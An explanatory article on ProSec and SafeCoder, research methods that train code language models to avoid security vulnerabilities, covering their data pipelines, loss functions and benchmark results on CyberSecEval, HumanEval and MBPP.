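# ProSec: training code models to write secure code with synthesized vulnerability scenarios

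## Insecure code from language models, and how SafeCoder tried to prevent it

ProSec is a training method that reduces security vulnerabilities in the output of code models, which are large language models that write program code from instructions. Researchers at Purdue University and Rutgers University posted it in November 2024 and published it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. They create programming tasks likely to produce known kinds of security mistake, have the model repair its own insecure answers, and train it to prefer the repaired code. Much of the design responds to SafeCoder, a method that He, Vero and colleagues presented at ICML in 2024 in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*.

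Insecure code has been a problem since the first widely used coding assistants. In 2022 Hammond Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot programming tasks in which a security mistake was easy to make, and about 40% of the resulting programs contained a vulnerability. Open models did no better. In *Large Language Models for Code*, He and Vechev (2023) found that CodeGen, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, wrote secure code 59.1% of the time. They also cite a user study by the Copilot evaluators in which developers with an assistant did not write significantly more security bugs, though that result depends on a person reading each suggestion and rejecting the bad ones. The problem remains with larger and newer models. Kobza, Černý and colleagues (2026), in *AlquistCoder*, describe the security behaviour of coding assistants as uneven, and *Toward Secure Code Generation*, presented at the software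 testing conference ISSTA in 2026, reports that models often write code that looks functional but is insecure.

### Why a code model writes vulnerable code

Suppose a developer asks for a function that shows a visitor's comment on a web page. Here are two ways to write its last line in Python:

```python
return "<p>" + comment + "</p>"
return "<p>" + html.escape(comment) + "</p>"
```

For an ordinary comment such as "Nice photo", the two lines produce the same page. But a visitor can also submit a comment that contains a script. The first line copies the script into the page, so it runs in every visitor's browser and may give the attacker the visitor's login session. In the second line, `html.escape` turns the angle brackets into harmless text, so the browser displays the script instead of running it. Programmers call this sanitizing. In one of the real fixes in He and Vechev's training data,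 a developer similarly repaired a function by wrapping the user's text in a single call to an escaping function.

A model learns to write the unsafe version because its training data includes public repositories, which contain a lot of vulnerable code. When it learns to predict what programmers usually write next, it also learns their usual mistakes. Standard coding tests do little to correct this because they check whether the program works, and both versions above work.

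Security researchers classify such mistakes using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the non-profit MITRE's numbered catalogue of weakness types. The missing escape is CWE-79, cross-site scripting. *PurpCode* (2025), a later paper on secure code models, counts 943 entries in the catalogue. Some are far more common or dangerous than others, and MITRE publishes a list of the worst 25. Most research on code models takes its targets from this list.

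To find weaknesses in thousands of generated programs, researchers mostly use a static analyser, a program that looks for insecure patterns in code without running it. They usually choose GitHub's CodeQL, whose rules are written as queries. One query, for example, finds every place where a program uses a pointer that may be null. Static analysis takes little compute and works on fragments that could not run by themselves, but it is only approximate. While preparing their tests, He and Vechev found two faulty queries in CodeQL's official collection. One missed a real vulnerability and the other flagged safe code. Such errors matter because researchers often use the same kind of tool to select a method's training data and then to grade the result.

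### Where in training security could enter

Developers train a code model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) in an enormous body of text and code. Instruction tuning then trains it on pairs of instructions and good answers, so that it follows requests rather than merely continuing text. Many developers add preference optimization, which trains the model on prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected answer, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

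Security training has to leave a model able to solve ordinary coding tasks, since a model that refused to write any code would produce no vulnerabilities but would be useless. This ability, called utility, is usually measured by pass@1, the share of tasks the model solves on its first attempt, as judged by running unit tests.

The simplest remedy would be to ask for secure code in the prompt. He and colleagues tried this on four instruction-tuned models and gained little. For GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, a general request for security raised the share of secure programs from 63.3% to 67.8%. A warning about the exact CWE raised it to 71.0%, but a real user would seldom know the relevant CWE in advance. For Mistral-Instruct-7B, even the specific warning added less than three percentage points. These are 2023 models, and stronger ones may respond better, but the result explains why the researchers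 turned to training.

### SVEN: steering a model with learned prefixes

The first of the training methods, He and Vechev's SVEN, trains a prefix, a short sequence of learned vectors, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prefix acts like text the model has already processed before the user's code, and attention carries its influence into every token that follows. He and Vechev trained one prefix to produce secure code and another to produce vulnerable code, so that they could study what an attacker could do. Each prefix adds only about 0.1% to the number of parameters.

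The secure prefix raised CodeGen's rate of secure code from 59.1% to 92.3%, but lowered its pass@1 on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, from 14.0% to 11.7%. The training data consisted of only 803 pairs of Python and C/C++ functions, before and after a security fix, covering nine CWEs. He and Vechev inspected the fixes by hand because existing collections contained many edits that weren't security fixes, such as a changed directory name. When they skipped the inspection and trained on about 19 times as many pairs, both security and correctness were worse.

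So the quality of the training data mattered more than the quantity, but inspecting data by hand is slow, and extending SVEN to a new CWE requires more inspection. He and Vechev also designed SVEN for models that complete partial programs, but by 2024 most people used models that take instructions.

### How SafeCoder collects its data

SafeCoder reduces this labour by automatically searching GitHub for commits that repair vulnerabilities. A commit is a recorded change to a project, usually with a short message. He and colleagues started with more than 145 million commits and filtered them in two steps.

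The first filter was fast but crude. It kept a commit if the message contained keywords related to one of the target CWEs and the change was small, at most 40 lines in two files, on the assumption that a large change probably mixes the fix with other work. About 150,000 commits passed. CodeQL then analysed the whole project before and after each commit. A commit counted as a real fix only if CodeQL found a given type of vulnerability beforehand and none of that type afterwards.

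The second step eliminated most of the remaining material. CodeQL could analyse only 25,000 of the projects, typically because the others depended on libraries that the pipeline could not resolve. Of the projects it analysed, 4.9% contained a verified fix, which yielded 1,211 samples. Two CWEs dominated, so the team reduced their numbers. It also removed a few apparent CodeQL errors and added ten samples for null pointer dereference (CWE-476), because the GitHub samples for it were too uniform. The final dataset had 465 samples across 23 CWEs and six programming languages.

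Each sample also needs an instruction, because the model is being trained to answer requests. To produce it, GPT-4 was given both versions of the function and told to write a short description of what they have in common, leaving out anything specific to security. The finished sample is therefore an everyday request with one safe and one unsafe answer.

He and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a Python function that generates an RSA key, which programs use for encryption. The insecure and secure answers are identical except that the first calls `RSA.generate(bits=1024)` and the second calls `RSA.generate(bits=2048)`. Current recommendations set a minimum of 2,048 bits, so the shorter key is an instance of CWE-326, inadequate encryption strength.

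### How SafeCoder trains on it

Training on every token of the RSA example would mostly teach the model about import statements and function headers, which don't affect security. SafeCoder therefore compares the two versions token by token and builds a mask for each, with a 1 for every token that differs and a 0 for every token the versions share. In the RSA example, the mask selects only the key length. Across the collected data, about 9% of the tokens differ.

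Let *i* be the instruction, *o*ˢᵉᶜ the secure program, *o*ᵛᵘˡ the vulnerable one, and *m* the mask of whichever program is in question. For the secure program, SafeCoder minimizes a masked likelihood loss:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{sec}} = -\sum_{t} m^{\text{sec}}_t \cdot \log P(o^{\text{sec}}_t \mid o^{\text{sec}}_{<t},\, i)$$

Here *P* is the probability that the model assigns to token *t*, given the instruction and all the tokens before it. This is the ordinary loss of instruction tuning, except that the mask removes every token without security relevance. Lowering it makes the secure tokens more probable. For the vulnerable program there is an unlikelihood loss, which works in the opposite direction:

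$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{vul}} = -\sum_{t} m^{\text{vul}}_t \cdot \log\bigl(1 - P(o^{\text{vul}}_t \mid o^{\text{vul}}_{<t},\, i)\bigr)$$

For example, if each key length is a single token and the model initially gives "1024" a probability of 0.7 and "2048" a probability of 0.2, the secure loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.61, and the vulnerable loss is −log 0.3, or about 1.20. If training moves the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.85, the secure loss falls to about 0.16 and the vulnerable loss to about 0.11. The unlikelihood loss approaches zero as the bad token becomes improbable, so it then has little further effect on training. If the ordinary loss were simply negated instead, it would keep falling without limit as the token became less likely.

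Training on security alone could damage the model's other abilities, so SafeCoder mixes the security samples into an ordinary instruction-tuning dataset. Each training step draws a random sample from the combined data. An ordinary sample gets the ordinary loss, and a security sample gets the sum of the two masked losses. The ordinary data was five or twelve times larger than the security data, depending on the experiment, so SafeCoder adds little computation to a training run.

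The collection had few examples of some weaknesses, with only one of CWE-732 (wrong permissions on a resource) and two of CWE-338 (a weak random number generator). To compensate, He and colleagues counted each combination of CWE and programming language as a class and duplicated examples at random until every class had at least 20, or 40 for general-purpose models. In repeated runs on one model, this raised the average security score and made scores vary less.

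### What SafeCoder achieved

He and colleagues applied SafeCoder to six open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, three made for code and three general-purpose. To test security, they generated 100 programs for each of 60 scenarios, discarded those that could not compile or parse, and checked the rest with CodeQL. After ordinary instruction tuning, the models wrote secure code between 59% and 70% of the time. With SafeCoder added, the range rose to between 89% and 93%. The results for CodeLlama-7B, a code model from Meta, are typical. MBPP is a second set of basic programming problems.

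| CodeLlama-7B | Secure programs | HumanEval pass@1 | MBPP pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 57.0% | 28.6% | 35.9% |
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 66.6% | 36.8% | 37.8% |
| Instruction tuning with SafeCoder | 91.2% | 35.9% | 35.1% |

He et al. describe SafeCoder's gains as "security-for-free", which is nearly right. On HumanEval, all six models scored slightly lower with SafeCoder than without it, by 0.9 to 2.7 points. MBPP scores showed no such pattern, and one model gained more than five points. The HumanEval losses look small next to a gain of some 20 to 30 points in security. However, security and utility were measured on different tasks, so neither score shows whether a given secure program also works.

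The team then removed parts of the method one at a time. StarCoder-1B, another of the code models, wrote secure code 92.1% of the time with the full method, 87.0% without the unlikelihood loss, and 79.9% without the masks. Its rate dropped the most, to 74.1%, when it was trained on SVEN's pairs without the newly collected data. The same change lowered the rate for Phi-2, a general-purpose model, from 90.9% to 69.2%. Removing the unlikelihood loss also affected Phi-2 more than StarCoder-1B, lowering its rate to 79.0%.

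Results on weaknesses that were absent from the training data support the same conclusion. SafeCoder raised the share of secure code from 57.7% to 67.4% for Mistral-7B, but barely changed it for CodeLlama-7B and Phi-2 and lowered it from 61.4% to 57.4% for StarCoder-1B. The main test included at least one scenario for every combination of CWE and language in the collected data, so its 90% figure measures performance on weaknesses the models had been trained on, and a developer who wants protection against another CWE needs examples of it.

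### Synthetic fixes before ProSec

A language model can write examples if GitHub does not supply enough. *HexaCoder* (Hajipour, Schönherr and colleagues, 2024), which appeared two months before ProSec, used GPT-4 to do this. It started with 2,042 programs that older language models had generated and CodeQL had confirmed were vulnerable, and asked GPT-4 to repair them. Each request included CodeQL's report, which gave the line number and type of the weakness, and a hint on how to prevent it, adapted mainly from MITRE's catalogue. CodeQL then checked the repairs, and 1,776 programs passed. In a smaller trial, GPT-4 repaired 43% of programs unaided, 63% with the report, and 84% with both the report and the hint.

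Hajipour and colleagues trained completion models on the repaired programs with a masked loss like SafeCoder's, but without a loss on the vulnerable versions. They also had the model propose additional libraries to import, such as one with an escaping function, before writing the program. On one benchmark, a CodeGen model produced 456 vulnerable programs in its original form, 368 with SVEN and 65 with HexaCoder. Much of that gain comes from the import step rather than the training data. For a smaller CodeGen model on the Python tasks, training alone cut the count from 281 to 174, and adding the import step cut it to 81.

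HexaCoder thus showed that synthetic pairs can replace mined ones, at least for the 11 CWEs it targeted. Its weak point is that nothing in the pipeline checks whether a repaired program still does what it did before, which Hajipour and colleagues acknowledge they cannot guarantee. CodeQL confirms only that the flagged pattern is gone. The vulnerable programs also did not come from the models being trained, so they may not match the mistakes those models make.

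### Two complaints about SafeCoder

ProSec raises two objections to SafeCoder. The first is that real fixes are scarce, since SafeCoder's search of 145 million GitHub commits yielded only 465 samples, or about one per 312,000 commits. For training, He and colleagues added SVEN's 803 hand-checked pairs, which made 1,268 samples over 25 CWEs, and enlarged the set further by duplicating samples from rare classes. ProSec elsewhere gives the size of SafeCoder's dataset as 1.5 thousand entries, which most likely describes this merged set, either rounded up or with some of the duplicates included.

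The complaint holds with either number, since even 25 CWEs are a small part of the catalogue, but it somewhat overstates how rare fixes are in practice. Five out of six candidate commits were dropped because CodeQL could not analyse the project, not because they were found to be false. Better tools would recover some of these, but each project fails analysis for its own reasons, and fixes for weaknesses that developers seldom repair in public would still be rare.

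The other objection to SafeCoder is that it adds security during instruction tuning, starting from a pretrained model. Most people who want a safer code model start from a released one, which has already been through instruction tuning and often further training, on data that its developer may keep private. To use SafeCoder, they would have to go back to the pretrained version and redo all the later training, probably with worse data than the original developer had. The SafeCoder paper itself states that the method does not cover models that are already instruction-tuned. ProSec starts from an instruction-tuned model and adds security training through preference optimization.

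## How ProSec builds its training data and trains on it

ProSec uses two language models to generate the whole sequence of task, vulnerable answer and repair, whereas SafeCoder's data consists of repairs that programmers published. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, writes the tasks. The target model, the code model that ProSec is meant to make more secure, writes the code and repairs it.

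The sections below follow one example task, for Python and CWE-78 (OS command injection). A program has this weakness when it builds an operating-system command from text that an outsider controls.

### Writing tasks that invite a mistake

The pipeline starts with ordinary requests from Infinity-Instruct, a large open dataset for instruction tuning. Claude lists situations in which the chosen weakness tends to arise in the chosen language. For command injection in Python, one such situation is a program that passes a file name to a shell command. Claude then rewrites an ordinary request to fit one of these situations. For example, a request to sort a list of file names might become a request for a small tool that asks the user for a directory and prints its contents. The result, called a vulnerability-inducing instruction, sounds like everyday work and has a safe solution, but a careless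 solution contains command injection (CWE-78).

The code repository for *ProSec* has 38 prompts for this step, one for each combination of weakness and language. The prompts require Claude to write tasks on which a developer is "very likely to make mistakes". Each task must sound natural, suit the language and need no more than 100 lines of code. If the original request isn't about programming, Claude must invent a programming task in a similar context. Claude must not ask for unsafe code or describe the weakness, even in paraphrase. Claude drafts a task, checks that it is reasonable, revises it if necessary, and finally checks it for direct instructions to write vulnerable code.

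Without these prohibitions, a task could ask for unsafe code, and training the model against code that met the request would teach it to ignore instructions. A task could also describe the weakness, and the description could act as a warning that keeps the model from making its usual mistakes.

The prompts for CWE-119, CWE-200 and CWE-22 all wrongly expand the number as "Common Weakness Enumeration 502", apparently left over from a template for CWE-502. A correct description of the weakness follows, so the mistake probably did little harm. More strangely, one prompt pairs CWE-119, memory access outside a buffer, with JavaScript, which does not let programmers manage memory directly. Claude has to look for tasks in which JavaScript code interacts with C or C++.

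The 38 prompts cover 13 weakness types in eight languages. SafeCoder's training data covered 25 types, so ProSec relieves the scarcity of data by producing many more examples of each weakness rather than by covering more weaknesses. Adding a weakness type costs little, because Claude writes about 10,000 instructions for one type for about five US dollars. Even if every combination of weakness and language needed its own run, all 38 would cost less than 200 dollars. ProSec then clusters the instructions by similarity and keeps 2,000 per type, so that near-duplicates don't dominate.

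### Flagging and repairing the answers

The target model now answers the instructions. For the directory tool, its program might contain this line:

```python
os.system("ls " + path)
```

If the user types `photos`, the program lists that folder, but for `photos; rm -r photos` the shell runs two commands, and the second deletes the folder.

ProSec finds such answers with a static analyser called the Insecure Code Detector, which Meta introduced in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) together with a secure-coding benchmark. The detector uses regular expressions, weggli rules for C and C++, and Semgrep rules for a wider range of languages. Its roughly 189 patterns cover 50 CWEs in eight languages. Unlike CodeQL, which failed on most of SafeCoder's candidates, it accepts incomplete code and even code that does not parse, so it suits the short programs that a model writes. But it looks only for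 insecure coding practices and does not establish that an attacker could exploit a particular program.

The target model then gets its own program back with the analyser's report and rewrites it. A good repair of the line above would be:

```python
subprocess.run(["ls", "--", path])
```

This version passes the path to `ls` as a single argument without a shell, so the semicolon has no special meaning. ProSec runs the analyser on the repaired program and keeps it only if the warning is gone. A security pair consists of the instruction, the repaired program as the preferred answer, and the vulnerable program as the rejected one.

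A model that has just made a mistake may not be good at correcting it. He and colleagues cite a study by Khoury and colleagues in which ChatGPT fell below minimal security standards in 16 of 21 cases and corrected only seven after further prompting. The analyser's report should help, as it helped GPT-4 in HexaCoder. The second check removes most of the failures, so a weak target model mainly leaves ProSec with fewer samples. But if the model cannot repair some kind of weakness even with the report, the training data will lack examples of that weakness, which the model presumably needs most.

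The larger worry is that the analyser itself may be unreliable, and two studies from November 2026 support this. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) compares analysers' warnings with the security checks of several benchmarks and finds that the analysers detect only a small part of the insecurity in generated code. On the benchmark SecEvalPlus, 80.0% to 83.3% of the flagged programs from two Qwen models were insecure, but so were 81.1% to 87.3% of all the working programs. A warning therefore gave no information about whether a program was insecure. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026), a test on C and C++, Semgrep flagged 46.5% of vulnerable cases and 47.9% of cases in which developers had fixed the vulnerability. Restricting the test to Semgrep's security rules hardly changed the result.

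For ProSec, a false alarm produces a "vulnerable" program with nothing wrong in it and a "repair" that only avoids a pattern. Checking again with the same rules cannot reveal the error. The harm probably depends on the type of weakness. If a program uses a weak random number generator to make a password, the function call is most of the problem, and a pattern can match it. But a buffer overflow depends on sizes that pattern matching usually cannot determine. The 2026 figures may also be too pessimistic for ProSec's data, because Claude wrote the tasks to bring out known weaknesses, while real C and C++ projects contain many subtler ones.

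### Why ProSec prefers repairs to answers that passed

ProSec uses repaired answers as the preferred ones. Some of the target model's original answers raise no warning and would be simpler to use, but they teach the model less. For the directory tool, one such answer might call `os.listdir(path)`, a Python function that lists a directory without a shell. This is a good solution, but a model trained to prefer it learns mostly about listing directories and little about running a command safely, which it will need when a task requires an outside program, for example to convert a video. Another answer might raise no warning only because it lists the current directory and never reads the user's input, so it doesn't do the task.

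Two separately written answers also differ in variable names, structure and comments, so much of the contrast between them is unrelated to security. A repair usually keeps most of the original program and changes the faulty part.

ProSec tested this choice in an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a method to measure its contribution. In the first version of the paper, the vulnerable code ratio, the share of generated programs that the analyser flags, was 27.81% with repairs and 33.66% without them. The utility score was 44.90 with repairs and 47.17 without. Repairs therefore made the model's code more secure, lowering the ratio by almost six points, but reduced utility by a little over two points.

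### Pairs that protect ordinary code

The loss of utility is unsurprising because repairs tend to add checks and escaping. A model repeatedly trained to prefer the more cautious program may start to add such code everywhere, which can break programs that don't need it. For example, if a function that should return the title "Tom & Jerry" first passes it through `html.escape`, it returns "Tom &amp;amp; Jerry" and fails a unit test that checks for the correct title.

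To prevent this, ProSec adds utility pairs, in which the prompt is an ordinary task, the preferred answer is the target model's normal code, and the rejected answer is repaired code. With these pairs included, the training data favors the cautious style only on tasks that call for it, so the model has to use the task to tell when that style applies.

He and colleagues had encountered the same difficulty when they adapted SVEN to instruction-tuned models. They penalized departures from the model's original next-token probabilities and tried eight weights for the penalty between 0.2 and 25.6. As security increased across these settings, correctness generally fell. SafeCoder avoided the trade-off by mixing in ordinary instruction-tuning data, and ProSec uses utility pairs instead of that data.

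### Choosing utility pairs with an influence score

Only some of the normal code needs protection. To find it, ProSec first runs a short warm-up training and saves several checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive points in that training. It then measures how the probability of normal code changes as the repaired code becomes more likely.

The measurement uses *r*, the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to an answer *y* after a prompt *x*:

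$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The vertical bars around *y* denote its length in tokens. An average of −0.5 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.61, since *e* to the power −0.5 is 0.61. Values closer to zero mean that the model finds the answer more natural. At each checkpoint, ProSec computes two numbers:

$$f = r(x_n, y_n), \qquad g = -r(x_v, y_f)$$

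Here $x_n$ is the ordinary task, $y_n$ its normal answer, $x_v$ the vulnerability-inducing instruction, and $y_f$ the repaired program. Because of the minus sign, *g* falls as the repair becomes more probable. If *f* also falls, the normal answer is becoming less probable.

The influence score is the Kendall rank correlation between *f* and *g* over the checkpoints. To compute it, one takes every possible pair of checkpoints and asks whether *f* and *g* moved in the same direction between them. Those that did are concordant and the others discordant. The score is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant ones, divided by the total, and it runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the warm-up gives these values:

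| Checkpoint | *f* | *g* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.9 |
| 2 | −0.55 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −0.53 | 0.7 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.6 |

Four checkpoints make six pairs. Between checkpoints 2 and 3, *f* rises slightly while *g* falls, so that pair is discordant. In the other five pairs, both fall. The score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. This normal answer tends to become less likely as the model learns the repair, which makes it a good candidate for a utility pair. A score near −1 would mean the two answers were becoming more likely together, so a utility pair would be unnecessary.

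A rank correlation measures only the direction of change, so a normal answer that becomes slightly less likely at every step scores as high as one whose likelihood collapses. With four checkpoints and no ties, it can take only seven values, so many candidates will share the same score. It also can't show that a particular repair caused the decline, since the model learns from many examples during the warm-up. It still seems a reasonable way to rank a large pool of candidates with little compute.

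### Training with SimPO

For preference optimization, ProSec uses a loss that Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed as a simpler alternative to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO compares the probabilities of the model in training with those of a frozen copy, the reference model. SimPO uses only the model in training, which saves memory and computation. With $y_w$ as the preferred answer and $y_l$ as the rejected one, the loss for a single pair is:

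$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\,] - \gamma\bigr)$$

Here, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how strongly the loss responds to the gap between the two answers' scores, and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the other's. ProSec sets β to 1.5 and γ to 0.5.

Suppose the preferred answer has an average log-probability of −0.4 and the rejected one −0.3, so the model still favours the vulnerable code. The expression in brackets is −0.1, the number inside σ is 1.5 × (−0.1) − 0.5 = −0.65, and the loss is about 1.07. If training moves the averages to −0.3 and −0.8, the number inside σ becomes 1.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.25, and the loss falls to about 0.58. When the two averages are equal, the loss is still 0.97 because of the margin. The preferred answer meets the margin when its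 average log-probability is about 0.33 higher than the rejected answer's, which means its typical token probability is about 1.4 times as high.

Meng and colleagues found that β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5 worked well for chat models. ProSec's β is below that range, but its required gap, γ divided by β, is well within the range of gaps their values would give.

The average is especially useful for security pairs because a repair with added checks is usually longer than the program it replaces, and a longer answer nearly always has a lower sum of log-probabilities. To give the repair the higher sum, training would have to inflate the probability of long answers in general. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length, their models produced longer and worse text. They also found that after training with DPO, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability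 in only about half of the training pairs. A model generates text from its own probabilities, without using a reference model, so SimPO's training objective is closer to what determines the model's output.

Both methods work best when the answers resemble what the model would write anyway. In experiments on instruction-tuned models, Meng and colleagues had the model write five answers to each prompt and used a separate scoring model to select the best and the worst. ProSec also uses the target model's own code, but it checks that code with the analyser and uses a repaired version in place of the best answer.

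SimPO has no explicit penalty for drifting away from the original model. Meng and colleagues observed only a small drift, which they attribute partly to a low learning rate and partly to preference data that covers many domains. Security pairs alone would lack that breadth, which is another reason to include ordinary tasks.

Unlike SafeCoder, ProSec does not mask the tokens that the two programs share. Comparing the programs partly makes up for this, because the model assigns identical probabilities to their tokens up to the first difference, and these cancel exactly if the programs are equally long. But dividing by the length also reduces the effect of a small change on the loss. In SafeCoder's RSA key example, the model at first gives the short key a probability of 0.7 and the long one 0.2. If the programs have 30 tokens and the other tokens are equally likely in both, the SimPO loss starts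 at about 1.01. When the probabilities reach 0.1 and 0.85, SafeCoder's losses are close to zero, but the SimPO loss is still 0.91. ProSec therefore keeps changing the model long after it has learned to choose the secure key, and some of these changes can affect parts of the program that have nothing to do with security.

The training needs little hardware. The researchers trained the model on two Nvidia A100 GPUs with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them.

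### The two designs compared

SafeCoder and ProSec differ most in what the model can learn from the data. SafeCoder's fixes come from GitHub and may contain techniques that the model has never used. ProSec's repairs are ones the target model could already write once it had seen the analyser's report, so the training mainly teaches it to write them without the report. This limits how much new security knowledge the model can gain, but it also means the examples address mistakes the model itself makes.

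| | SafeCoder | ProSec |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Security fixes from GitHub, plus SVEN's hand-checked pairs | Tasks that Claude 3.5 Haiku adapts from Infinity-Instruct, with answers and repairs from the target model |
| Training stage | Instruction tuning of a pretrained model | Preference optimization of an instruction-tuned model |
| Loss | Masked likelihood for secure code, masked unlikelihood for vulnerable code | SimPO |
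| Part of the answer in the loss | Only the tokens that differ | The whole answer |
| Protection of utility | Ordinary instruction-tuning data in the same run | Utility pairs |
| Whose code the model learns from | Human programmers' | Its own |

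## What the ProSec experiments found

ProSec tested two released code models, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Meta's CodeLlama-7B-Instruct. It compared each original model with two copies, one trained on SafeCoder's data and the other on ProSec's own data.

The ProSec experiments measured security with 694 tasks from CyberSecEval, Meta's secure-coding benchmark. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* built the benchmark by running the Insecure Code Detector over open-source projects. Where the detector found an insecure line, a language model turned the surrounding code into a request, for example for a C program that parses a CSV file. In the test, a code model answers the request and the detector checks the answer for insecure patterns.

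The 694 tasks cover 38 combinations of programming language and CWE, all of which are in SafeCoder's training data. This makes the comparison fairer to SafeCoder, which had improved most models little on weaknesses outside that data. ProSec's prompts also target 38 combinations, apparently the same ones, so the test doesn't show how well either method works on unfamiliar weaknesses. The researchers measured utility with multilingual versions of HumanEval and MBPP.

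### How much more secure the models became

The table gives each model's average vulnerable code ratio.

| Training | Phi-3-mini | CodeLlama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, no further training | 50.57% | 52.04% |
| Released model trained on SafeCoder's data | 44.72% | 40.33% |
| Released model trained on ProSec's data | 33.47% | 26.04% |
| Pretrained model, instruction-tuned with SafeCoder | – | 42.88% |

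*ProSec* reports that the improvement did not reduce the models' utility. It also describes its models as "25.2% to 35.4% more secure compared to previous work". These figures are relative reductions in flagged code, measured against the models trained on SafeCoder's data. For Phi-3-mini, the rate was 33.47%, compared with 44.72% for the SafeCoder-trained model, a reduction of 11.3 percentage points, or 25.2%. For CodeLlama, the reduction was 14.3 points, or 35.4%.

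The increase in secure programs is smaller than the phrase "more secure" might imply. The share of programs without a warning rises from 55.3% to 66.5% for Phi-3-mini, an increase of about a fifth, and from 59.7% to 74.0% for CodeLlama, about a quarter. The improvement is larger when ProSec is compared with the released models, where it removes about a third of the flagged programs for Phi-3-mini and half for CodeLlama.

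The gaps between ProSec and SafeCoder are too large to be due to chance. With 694 tasks and one program per task, chance could move a ratio by three or four percentage points in either direction, and the gaps are several times that.

The researchers also applied ProSec to three other models, and the ratio fell by 7.3 to 12.5 points. These falls are smaller than the 17.1 and 26.0 points for Phi-3-mini and CodeLlama, but they show that the method works on other models too. The team's model collection on Hugging Face, prosecalign's *Released ProSec Checkpoints & ProSec paper*, includes trained versions of Phi-4-mini and of a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters. All of these models are small, and the results don't show how much a far larger one would gain.

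### Tasks that draw out mistakes

ProSec's synthesized tasks led the target model to write vulnerable code roughly 25 times as often as tasks from an ordinary instruction-tuning dataset did. This higher rate let the researchers build a dataset seven times the size of SafeCoder's without searching GitHub.

By the same figure, even if every synthesized task had produced a flagged program, ordinary tasks would have done so at most 4% of the time, assuming the comparison used equal numbers of tasks. CyberSecEval's tasks, like ProSec's, come from situations in which mistakes are likely, so Phi-3-mini's ratio of 50% in the table is a poor guide to how often it makes security mistakes in everyday work. The 38 combinations may also be harder than the rest of the benchmark, since the seven models that Meta's team tested in 2023 wrote insecure code in only 30% of cases on average.

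### Why ProSec scores better than SafeCoder

ProSec differs from SafeCoder in the amount and kind of data, the stage of training and the loss. Several ablations help separate the effects of these differences. The ratios in the ablations are lower than those in the main table for either model, so the ablation results are best compared with one another.

To separate the effects of data type and data quantity, the researchers cut ProSec's dataset to the size of SafeCoder's. The model trained on this smaller set had a ratio of 28.9%, compared with 33.1% for SafeCoder's data and 25.0% for the full ProSec dataset. About half of the 8.1-point gain (4.2 points) remains when the datasets are the same size, and the rest comes from having more data.

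The 4.2-point gap is small enough that some of it could be due to chance. One possible cause, and the one that best fits the design, is that ProSec's examples contain the target model's own mistakes, while SafeCoder's do not. Another is that ProSec's examples come from the same detector that grades the test, which could produce a gap of this size without making the code any safer. The ablation doesn't separate these two effects.

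Adding more data had diminishing returns. Increasing the dataset about sevenfold lowered the ratio by 3.9 points, slightly less than switching from SafeCoder's data to the same amount of ProSec's did. The extra data was probably still worth having, since Claude writes tasks cheaply.

The stage of training seems to matter less for security. CodeLlama had a ratio of 42.88% when the researchers added SafeCoder's data during instruction tuning, and 40.33% when they used it to train the released model. The comparison isn't clean, because the first model started from Meta's pretrained version and the second from Meta's instruction-tuned version. Still, a 2.6-point difference is no reason to think that the later stage by itself produces much safer code. The main advantage of training at the later stage is that it works on released models.

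The choice of loss had a larger effect than any of these. The ratio was 25.39% with SimPO and 34.65% with the older DPO. This 9.3-point gap is larger than the difference between SafeCoder's data and the full ProSec dataset in the size experiment. The standard method scored similarly in both experiments (25.0% and 25.39%), which suggests that they are comparable. If they are, ProSec's data with DPO did no better than SafeCoder's data.

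One possible reason is that DPO often leaves the rejected answer with the higher average probability, as Meng and colleagues found earlier, so the model would still tend to write the vulnerable version. DPO is also sensitive to its settings, and a longer search for good ones might have narrowed the gap. In either case, reusing ProSec's data with another preference loss may not give the same result.

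### Repairing code at run time instead

The ProSec researchers also tested using an analyser's warnings without further training the model. They ran the analyser on each program the model wrote and sent the program back with the report until the warning disappeared. After up to five attempts, 26.3% of the programs still had a warning, close to ProSec's 25.0%. After up to ten attempts, the share was 19.4%, clearly better than ProSec.

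So repeated repair can beat the training on this measure, but it needs extra attempts every time someone asks for code. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* found that FDSP, a repair method that gives the model the analyser's report and tries several candidate fixes, used up to 9.8 times as many output tokens as a single answer. PromSec, which repeatedly rewrites the code to reduce the number of warnings, used up to 24.1 times as many. A model trained with ProSec needs only one answer and no analyser.

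The comparison probably also overstates how well repeated repair works. The repair loop stops when the warning is gone, and the test then checks for warnings, so a repair that only hides the problem counts as a success. ProSec has a smaller advantage of the same kind, because it uses the analyser in training but not when the model answers the test tasks. A developer could combine the two methods, using ProSec to reduce the number of programs that need repair.

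### Low ratios from useless code

The vulnerable code ratio can be misleading when read alone. In one ablation with few utility pairs, the detector flagged only 6% of the model's programs, far below any ratio in the main table. But the model's utility fell to between 12% and 15%, so it had lost most of its ability to program.

A program can avoid a warning by doing less. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* notes that models which produce unusable code may do well on its security measure, so its benchmark also scores quality by how closely the answer's text resembles the original open-source code. This is a weak safeguard, because a good program can look quite different from the original and a broken one can look nearly identical.

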